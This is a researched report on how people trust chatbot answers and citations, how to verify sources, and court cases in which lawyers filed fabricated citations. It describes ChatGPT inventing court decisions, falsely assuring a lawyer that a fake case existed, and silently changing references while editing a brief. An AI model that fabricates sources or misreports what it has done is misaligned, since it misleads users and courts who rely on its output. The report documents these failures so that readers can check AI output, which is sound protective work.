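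Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be meaningful. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, a relevant citation added 0.39 points and a random one added about 0.13, roughly a third as much. The evidence for the effect of random citations is weak, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

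Li and Aral's larger experiment also found that references had a small effect, raising trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale, and by more among people without a college degree. In some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. This made no detectable difference to trust, even on the first question, where participants spent the most time. Most people evidently did not notice the bad link or did not care. But the other references in those answers were sound, so the result does not show how people would react if every link were bad.

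Theta's links made wrong answers seem better justified too. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, participants rated its justification at 3.9 out of 7 with links and 2.8 without. Yet they were less likely to accept the wrong answer when it had links (68%, against 78% without). All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the error. An unsupported citation from ChatGPT would reassure readers in the same way, but wouldn't give them a source they could use to correct the answer.

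A chatbot can also sound authoritative without giving a link, by writing "research shows" or "experts recommend". In Biswas and Lin's data, 32% of the answers that users could have checked contained such language, and 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a manual check suggested that about a third of the matches were false. The second may be too low, because the saved conversations had lost some of the links that users saw. Even so, claims of authority were far more common than links in these records.

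### How often people open the links

Browsing records show what people do when no researcher has asked them to judge an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing. In March 2025, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one.

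The summaries may not have caused the whole drop in clicks from 15% to 8%. Li and Aral ran thousands of searches and found that Google showed AI results for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. People looking for a website have to click to reach it, so searches without a summary would attract more clicks anyway. The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison, but it counts visits rather than people, and many of the questions may have been too trivial to check.

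People opened links more often in the Theta experiment, clicking at least one source for 26% of the answers that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, while 45 clicked at least one every time. The rate was 64% in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people explained their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT. People who know that a researcher is watching probably check more than they would at home.

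When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. Even after opening a real page on the subject, participants still got 63% of the answers wrong. Besides opening a source, readers have to find the relevant passage, understand it and trust it over the chatbot.

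Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it to see the web address. Participants did this for only about 10% of the answers with citations. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether seeing the address lowered their trust or they looked because they already had doubts.

Users can also question the chatbot itself. Biswas and Lin found that users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers. This is far above the 1% of visits in Pew's data, but the two figures measure different things. A user who types "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same system, whereas a link leads to a separate source. In the 10% of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. The records came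 from people who had shared their chats or agreed to their collection, and don't show whether users checked answers elsewhere.

The experiments by Steyvers, Li, Ding, Kim and their colleagues all recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rather than from student classes. But participants had little at stake, and someone deciding whether to take a pill may check more carefully. The answers came from models and search tools from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer errors, but readers may still respond similarly to length and links.

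### A trial of medical decisions

Consulting a chatbot is harder than reading one prepared answer because the user also has to decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led team gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of illnesses and asked which conditions might be relevant and what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web. A fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

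The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when given the full description | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| The model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |

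The first drop, from over 90% to about 70%, occurred during the conversation. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out necessary information in their first message, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. Similarly, if the woman with the sore back asked whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning lisinopril, she could get an answer that is correct in general but wrong for her.

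The models contributed to this drop too. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second drop, to under 35%, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3 on average, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking from the suggestions. The models contributed to the drop by mixing correct suggestions with wrong ones, but participants also failed to use correct information on their screens. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

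The models' own errors were more serious when they advised what to do. Even with the full description, GPT-4o chose the right level of care in only 65% of cases, Command R+ in 56% and Llama 3 in 49%. Participants who used these models chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, about the same as the group without chatbots. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without chatbots as among participants who used them.

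These models date from 2024, and participants were imagining their symptoms, so the trial can't show how today's ChatGPT would perform with patients. Better models would probably make fewer errors caused by missing knowledge. They might also ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher test scores may not lead to better results with real users. When they had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. Error rates like OpenAI's, which are based only on the model's replies, wouldn't account for symptoms a user left out or correct advice a user ignored.

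### Giving up on a useful tool after one error

People can also trust a chatbot too little. Suppose ChatGPT answers about 90% of a user's questions correctly, and she would get about 75% right by searching on her own. There is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of its first ten answers will be wrong. If she notices an error and stops using ChatGPT, her wrong answers will rise from about 10 per hundred to about 25.

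*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of the respondents, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Lower trust does not always mean less use. One respondent had become a little suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Another would never trust it on important questions outside their own knowledge, which is more sensible than giving it up altogether.

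Experiments show that people sometimes do worse because they trust a chatbot too little. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. In the Theta experiment, participants rejected a third of the right answers that came without an explanation or links. But Ding and colleagues found that people who had checked an irrelevant citation did not trust the next few answers any less. None of these experiments let people stop using the chatbot, so they can't show how many would abandon it after an error.

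People who reject a chatbot lose something only if it is better than the alternative. In the medical trial, people without a chatbot did as well as those with one, or better, so avoiding these models for such decisions would have lost them nothing. This may not be true of newer models. Experiments have shown that people accept wrong answers, but the evidence that they give up on good tools comes mostly from what they say about their trust.

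### Whether the standing warning changes behaviour

ChatGPT shows users a standing notice that it can make mistakes. Li and Aral tested a similar warning by having one group of 812 people read a short introduction to AI search, which said that it could misinterpret sources and get facts wrong. On average, this did not change their trust in the answers, and they clicked less than people who hadn't read it. Trust rose among people who had never used generative AI. But the introduction also praised the system for relying on high-quality web pages, so it may have reassured people more than ChatGPT's plain warning does.

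Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to question or dispute an answer if it contained a disclaimer. But such disclaimers appear only in particular answers, often on subjects where people would be careful anyway. ChatGPT's standing notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. At best, it could lead people to check more often.

Some respondents in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* did not know about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". A concrete example may therefore affect people more than a general warning, which probably does little to change their behaviour.

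## How to check an answer and its citations

A full check has six steps: decide which claims matter, confirm that the source exists, open it, find the passage, compare it with the claim, and make sure the source is still valid. Following this order saves time because a source that fails one step needs no further checking. Opening the source is not enough by itself. In the Theta experiment, people who opened a real, relevant page still repeated most of the chatbot's errors. A University of Wisconsin Law School checklist for lawyers covers much the same steps.

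### Sort the claims by what an error would cost

The reader first splits the answer into single claims, including uncited ones, and asks what would happen if each were false. The reader then starts by checking those that, if false, could harm someone's health, lose them money or make them miss a court deadline. Claims that would not change any decision can wait or go unchecked.

Sorting keeps the reader from spending twenty minutes on a harmless detail, but it doesn't catch errors or reveal what ChatGPT left out. The Wisconsin checklist for lawyers therefore includes a search for contrary decisions and recent amendments that ChatGPT never mentioned. A patient can check for omissions by reading the warnings in the drug's official leaflet.

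### Confirm that the source exists

This search has to use an index that does not depend on ChatGPT.

| Source | Where to look | Why a real source may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | Crossref, PubMed for medicine, then Google Scholar | It is old, a preprint or from a regional journal |
| Court decision | CourtListener, an official reporter (a printed series of decisions) or the court clerk | Only a paid database carries it |
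| Book | A library catalogue such as WorldCat | The reference gives the wrong title or edition |
| Web page | The publisher's own site, then the Wayback Machine | The publisher has moved or deleted it |

The title is the best place to start when checking a cited paper. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked 176 references from GPT-4o. They searched Google Scholar, searched for the authors and the full title separately, tried other databases, and finally looked through the cited journal issue. They classified a reference as fabricated only if every search failed, which happened for 35 references.

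A reference can point to a real paper and still have wrong details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply missing medical references. When a reference led to a real paper, the journal was right 97% of the time, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was usually correct and the model had invented the others. A wrong co-author is therefore an error to correct, but it doesn't prove that the paper is fake.

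For court decisions, Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* suggests searching for the case name alone, then for the citation without the names. Both searches should lead to the same case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example that fails this test, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at 995 F.2d 348 is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, lets people look up one citation at a time. It covers about 18.1 million citations, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* (2024).

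Even a search result that matches the citation needs a quick read. In 2023, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main paid legal databases, briefly carried the text of an invented case because the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* had attached it to his ruling as a warning, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both have since added notices to such rulings. Book chapters also need a closer check. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, a 2023 study, 70% of the 23 chapters that GPT-4 cited did not exist, but most of the invented ones were attributed to real books. A catalogue entry for the book would have seemed to confirm them, so the reader has to check the table of contents.

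This step catches invented sources and mismatched names. It does not catch a real source that fails to support the claim.

### Open the source and compare the passage

If the link is dead, the reader can search for the page's title on the publisher's site. If a paywall blocks the article, a library may have it, and the abstract is often free. If checking the claim requires the full text and the reader can't get it, the claim remains unchecked. Opening the source shows whether the link is dead or the page is on the wrong subject, but not whether a page on the right subject contains evidence for the claim.

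To find the passage, the reader can search the page for a distinctive word or number from the claim, then for synonyms, since a leaflet may list ibuprofen under "anti-inflammatory painkillers". If a careful search finds nothing, then as far as the reader can tell, the source doesn't support the claim. Even if the reader finds the passage, ChatGPT may have changed its meaning.

A reader comparing an answer with the passage it cites should check who the passage is about, how large the effect is, under what conditions it holds and how certain the author is. Liu and colleagues planted small changes in real legal briefs to test checking software. They altered a sentence stating that certain rules "cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge" so that it applied to "any private policies" and included "under Kansas law". A reader looking only for the phrase "retaliatory discharge" would accept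 both versions. Readers should also check quotations word by word and read the surrounding sentences, since a court may be describing an argument that it goes on to reject.

Comparing an answer with the text it cites catches misquotations and many unsupported citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that even a good index can't reveal these errors without the text of the court decision. A passage can match the claim exactly and still be out of date.

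### Check that the source is still valid

A journal may have retracted a paper, meaning it withdrew the paper as unreliable. The notice should appear on the journal's page for the article, and the Retraction Watch database also lists retractions. For court decisions, the reader needs a citator, a tool that shows how later courts have treated a case and whether any has overruled it. CourtListener lacks this information, according to Liu and colleagues, but law libraries often have Westlaw or Lexis, which include it. The current version of a statute or official guidance should be on the government's own site.

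ChatGPT is a poor substitute for these records. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, including whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, but it answered all five questions correctly for only eight articles. Three tools sold for research did not answer all five correctly for any article. *AI misuse of retracted literature* found that 74 of ChatGPT-4o's 93 answers about stem cells relied on retracted articles. The researchers had built the questions from such articles, so ordinary questions would produce far fewer of these answers.

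This step catches retracted, overruled and replaced sources. It misses a source that is wrong but that nobody has corrected.

### Illustration: an answer with five citations

This example is invented, including its sources and timings. The woman who takes lisinopril asks ChatGPT about ibuprofen again, and this time it gives her five claims with a citation for each. She spends two minutes sorting them, then begins by checking the three that could hurt her if they are wrong. The table shows how many minutes she spends on each step.

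| Claim and source | Exists | Open | Find passage | Compare | Still valid | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A four-hour gap prevents the interaction (2017 trial) | 6 | – | – | – | – | 6 | Invented |
| A week of both drugs does not harm the kidneys (2019 trial) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | – | 9 | Real but unsupported |
| She can take both for ten days without asking anyone (health agency leaflet) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Outdated |
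| Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril (national drug guide) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Sound |
| A heat pad can ease a sore back (hospital page) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 6 | Dead link, page found elsewhere |

The first source, the trial by Hartwell and Osei, does not appear in Crossref, PubMed or Google Scholar, and the journal issue has a different article on the pages given. The second trial is real and its title mentions both drugs, but the researchers measured only blood pressure. It takes her five minutes to find that the article never mentions kidney function. The leaflet matches the claim word for word, but she finds a newer version on the agency's site that tells people on blood pressure tablets to ask a pharmacist first.

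The drug guide passes every step. The hospital link gives an error message, but she searches the hospital's site and finds the same page at a new address. She skips the last step for that page because a mistake about a heat pad would do little harm.

She then asks ChatGPT to turn the two remaining points into a short note for her pharmacist, and spends two minutes comparing the note with her sources. ChatGPT has changed "can weaken" to "cancels", so she changes it back. She has spent 2 minutes asking and 39 checking, a total of 41 minutes. Finding an answer without ChatGPT would have taken her 40.

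After 24 minutes, though, she already knew that none of the three risky claims had a source she could rely on, and she could have gone to the pharmacist then. The claims may still be true, since a true claim can have an invented citation, but ChatGPT gave her no good reason to believe them.

### Shortcuts that fail

If a reader asks the same chatbot whether a source is real, as a lawyer in *Mata* did, the answer comes from the model that may have invented the source. If the model has no record of the source, it has nothing to check against and may repeat the claim. A new answer based on a web search is more useful, but only because it may contain a link that the reader can check.

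A plausible title is not good evidence that a reference is real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) trained a program on 69,557 references from ten models to pick out the real ones from their text alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the title. The best version was right 79% of the time. A reader who has seen far fewer fakes is unlikely to do better by instinct. A docket number, which a court assigns to a case, is as easy to imitate as a title.

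A relevant answer isn't necessarily correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored 11,055 written answers for relevance and correctness, and found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

You can't tell whether a source exists just from whether its link works. Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a paper's page. In Linardon and colleagues' study, 33 of the fabricated references had a DOI, and 21 of these DOIs led to a real article on an unrelated subject. The study also found that 38% of the DOIs given for real sources were wrong, so a source may still exist even if its link fails.

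### What a second model or a fresh search adds

The public legal education site LawNow suggests putting the question to another AI tool and checking that tool's citations too. This can help to show whether a source exists. In Naser's study, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Repeating the request to the same model also helped: the match rate was 28.6% for references that appeared in one of three attempts and 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice. Models seldom make up the same title independently, but they often cite the same well-known papers. Agreement doesn't show that a paper supports the claim, however, and a real but obscure paper may appear only once.

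Agreement among models is weaker evidence about facts, because models often make the same mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one.

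*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. Checking an answer with a rival company's chatbot is therefore a less independent check than it might seem.

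Disagreement between answers is more useful than agreement, since at least one of them must be wrong or incomplete. A fresh web search can lead to a source the reader can judge directly, and it works best with neutral wording. Pages that all repeat the same press release count as one source.

### Automated reference checkers

Free tools can do part of the search for a source. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a website where a user pastes in one reference or a whole list. It searches Crossref first and, if there is no good match, two other large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It then scores how closely the title, authors, journal and year agree. If the title matches but many authors don't, the score is

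title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A perfect title with half the authors wrong therefore scores 75 out of 100, before further deductions for names that seem invented.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested CheckIfExist and four similar tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong DOI to a source nobody could find. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

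| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The test is small, and 26 of the bad references came from one document, so the ranking could easily change. But every tool flagged over a quarter of the good references, and false alarms would outnumber correct flags even more in a list with fewer bad references. In a list of 100 references with five bad ones, CheckIfExist would flag about 50 at these rates. Only about five of those would be bad, so a flag alone is weak evidence against a reference. The 50 it didn't flag would probably all be sound, so the tool would still halve the number of references to look up by hand.

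Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to gaps in the indexes and to software that misreads references in PDF files. Paywalls add to the problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch built the answer key for their BibTeX test, their lookup tool returned a usable record for 97% of the quantum computing entries but 49% of the medical ones, mainly because of paywalled journals. *Hallucination Detector* (Romero and Choudhary, 2026) reports that its tool caught most of a set of known fabrications but missed some that closely resembled one real paper.

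Tools that check legal citations have the same limits. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to CourtListener and web search. It found 83% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. It caught 84% of misrepresented decisions but only 18% of wrong page numbers, because the free databases lack the official page numbering. GPT-5 also wrongly flagged 24% of the 129 genuine citations in the test that CourtListener's lookup could not find, and Qwen3.5, a weaker model, flagged 66%.

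PelAIkan, a tool by Damien Charlotin, checks documents for AI hallucinations. Charlotin also keeps a database of court cases involving them. He reports that PelAIkan found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations in a Kansas brief, though the court had not settled whether the brief was accurate. His site links to such reports but gives no error rate for the tool. According to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), PelAIkan's free version covered three documents a month in June 2026.

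The tools Badalova and Mayr tested check only whether a reference matches a record, so the reader still has to compare the cited passage with the claim. Developers can also build link checks such as urlhealth into the model, but these don't make that comparison either.

### Check again after editing

When a user asks ChatGPT only to polish a text they have already verified, the model writes the whole text out again and can change a year, a surname or a quotation. It can also turn "may reduce" into "reduces", so that the cited source no longer supports the sentence.

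The closest measurement comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had models correct references using records from publishers and library databases. The models still introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8%, or 4.8% when they looked up the record and made the correction in a single step. The rate could be higher or lower for polishing prose, which is a different task.

The safest approach is to keep references and quotations out of the text that ChatGPT edits and put them back afterwards. If they stay in, a word processor's compare function will show every change. A list of the verified sources, with the passage that supports each claim, makes those changes quick to check. Comparing the versions catches changes made during editing, but not errors that the reader missed earlier.

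### Where lay checking ends

A reader can complete every step and still not know what the passage means for them. Suppose the drug guide advises caution with ibuprofen "if renal function is impaired". The woman can confirm that the sentence exists, matches ChatGPT's claim and is current, but she doesn't know how well her kidneys work, or whether "caution" means a lower dose or no ibuprofen at all.

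Self-represented litigants have the same difficulty with court decisions. They can confirm that a judge wrote a sentence but may not know whether it was part of the ruling or a nonbinding remark, or whether a court in another state has to follow it. In science, ChatGPT may report one trial's result correctly even though ten better trials contradict it. Topaz and colleagues checked only whether references were real and accurate. They did not assess whether each paper supported its claim, which they left to expert review.

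At that point, more searching mostly produces more passages that the reader can't judge. But the check still makes it easier to get help, because the woman can show her pharmacist the sentence about renal function and ask what it means for her, instead of asking whether ChatGPT's answer is right.

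## What happens when fabricated citations reach a court

In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer benefits from finding a bad citation, and the judge may check it too. Judges often publish what they found in decisions that describe, in unusual detail, how people came to rely on sources ChatGPT had invented and the consequences they faced.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel used sworn statements and the ChatGPT history to trace how the lawyer found his cases.

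The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years of experience but had practised only in state courts, and this case had moved to a federal one. His firm did not pay for Westlaw or Lexis, and its account with another service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that" the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country's law, then stated that a bankruptcy does pause the deadline, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for "case law in support", "specific holdings" and "more cases", but never asked whether the argument was right. ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions, six of which did not exist, and Schwartz quoted from the excerpts without having seen a full decision.

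Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023 after reading it only for style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and the few they had found did not support the argument. Schwartz had himself searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success, but he did not withdraw it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

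Castel could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. The lawyers filed excerpts of eight. *Varghese* began with a claim over a man's death, then described another man who had missed a flight because of overbooking. It named a judge from a different appeals court, and its citation led to an unrelated case. Another invented decision cited itself as precedent. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it was not genuine.

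Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and Lexis. Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange, which people often retell as a failed attempt to check the cases before filing. His statement of 25 May implied that the answer had misled him. On 6 June he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

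On 22 June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every real judge named as the author of an invented decision. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after Avianca objected, and wrote that if they had admitted the problem then, the record "would look quite different". He dismissed Mata's lawsuit the same day, ruling that a bankruptcy cannot pause the treaty's deadline. ChatGPT had given Schwartz six decisions supporting his argument, which genuine research might have shown was weak.

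### Summarising a transcript and polishing a draft

ChatGPT can invent facts even when a lawyer gives it the right documents. In *State v. Sandoval*, Stephen Aarons represented a man appealing a murder conviction and life sentence in New Mexico. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters story from September 2026.

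According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which draws on the court's order, Aarons admitted that his brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including an Officer Michelle Amarillo. The brief also attributed false testimony to real people, including a man who had supposedly received threats from the defendant, and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. A case law database would have exposed only the misrepresented decisions. To find the false testimony, Aarons needed to compare the brief with the transcript. He had the transcript, but admitted that he had not verified the brief before filing it.

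The New Mexico Supreme Court held the attorney in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. Internet For Lawyers' *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output* reports that the court also took him off the appeal and a public defender took over. The appeal was still pending in September, so it isn't known whether the episode will affect the result. An appeals court normally relies on the trial record, so false testimony in a brief could mislead it about what the jury heard.

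In a Connecticut case, the lawyer Ian Gottlieb represented a landlord in a dispute with a tenant over a rent increase. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor* (2026), he said that he researched the law in Lexis, wrote the brief and checked its citations, then pasted the draft into ChatGPT to improve its organisation and formatting and meet the word limit. ChatGPT changed some references and added others, and he filed the result on 9 January 2026 without noticing.

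Yale law students helped find the errors while working on a brief for organisations supporting the tenant. They wrote that one quotation did not appear in the cited case and that no other court had ever written the phrase, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI*. Gottlieb read their brief on 10 February and reported himself to the court's chief clerk the next day.

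In August, the Connecticut Supreme Court ordered the lawyer to take six hours of training, half of it on generative AI. He and his firm also had to donate $1,000 each to an organisation that trains lawyers in the subject, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Hartford *Courant*'s. The court noted that ChatGPT had made the changes without his knowledge. He had done his checks before the last edit, so they could not catch errors it introduced.

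### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. As of June 2025, its oldest entry was a ruling against a plaintiff with no lawyer, issued eight days before *Mata*, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The table shows how the list has grown.

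| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| End of 2025 | About 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

Charlotin added 39 cases from May 2025, a little over one a day. Between June and October 2026, his list grew by about five a day, though some additions may have been older decisions he had only just found.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026. It contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Of the US decisions, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Nearly all the rest involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others. US decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

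The database also records the type of error, and some decisions involve more than one. Of the 50 decisions dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 involved fabricated material (usually court decisions), 16 involved real material that the filer misrepresented, 11 involved false quotations and 2 involved overturned cases. Misrepresented material is probably more common than these figures suggest, because it is harder to spot than invented material.

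Courts rarely establish which tool produced the error. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these name ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 name Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Some name more than one. ChatGPT may appear most often because more people use it, so these figures can't show whether it invents cases more often than other tools.

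The total also can't show how often AI invents cases, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Suppose they prepared 1,000 in one year, 5% contained an invented case, and courts noticed 20% of those. The database would gain 10 entries. If they prepared 10,000 the next year, 2.5% contained an invented case, and courts noticed 40% of those, it would gain 100. Entries would rise tenfold even though the error rate had halved. The real trend could be better or worse than in this example.

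Some entries record a warning or an order to explain rather than a punishment. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as leading to a professional sanction.

### Why people still file invented cases

Lawyers who repeat the error after a court has caught them are better evidence that sanctions fail than the growth of the database, because the number of cases might have grown even faster without sanctions. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found that five lawyers were implicated in more than one of the 114 American cases she analysed, one of them in four cases within 30 days. In Connecticut, a federal judge ordered an employment lawyer to take three hours of training over invented quotations, a few months after the lawyer had been told to pay $500 for citing fake cases, according to *Connecticut Courts Require Verification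 Of AI Output In Filings* (Mealey's).

A fine deters people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT could not invent a case, and someone who believes that has no reason to fear being fined for citing an invented one. This excuse has become less convincing since 2023. Justice C. Shannon Bacon told Aarons that he had either buried his head in the sand or taken a gamble. Aarons had recently taken courses on using AI, yet he told Reuters that he had not understood how much it could hallucinate. He knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but he evidently did not expect one in a summary of a document he had supplied.

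Pfefferkorn, who works at Stanford, looked up the firms behind the 114 cases. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers in solo and small practices often have heavy caseloads and little support, and illness or caring for relatives can take up time they need for checking. They are also less likely to have a colleague read a brief before they file it. LoDuca read Schwartz's brief, but only for style.

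The 90% figure does not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn says small practices dominate the American legal profession, so their lawyers would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to make the mistake. To compare the risk across firm sizes, she would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. Two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers were also on the list.

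Lawyers also face pressure from clients. At a hearing in June 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers to resist clients who demand AI for legal research, according to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*. A client who sees ChatGPT produce an argument in a minute may not want to pay a lawyer for the hours needed to check it.

The penalty may also be small compared with the time saved. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000. Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win their cases because they were right on the merits. But he said their credibility was "in tatters", which may harm a lawyer more than the fine.

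Self-represented litigants have fewer ways to check citations than lawyers do. A lawyer whose legal database subscription doesn't cover a case can ask a colleague or a law library. Someone fighting an eviction may have only a phone and a few days, and may not know that a case citation can be looked up. Self-represented litigants also have no law licence to lose, so the threat of losing one doesn't deter them.

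### What each response costs a careful user

Courts have tried several responses, and some impose work on people who have done nothing wrong.

| Response | Cost to someone who uses AI carefully | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | None | Errors that nobody notices |
| Paying the opponent's legal fees | None, and it repays an opponent who found the errors | Filers who cannot pay |
| Referral to a disciplinary body | None | Self-represented litigants |
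| Disclosure of AI use | A statement in every filing, and perhaps the judge's suspicion | People who do not admit using AI |
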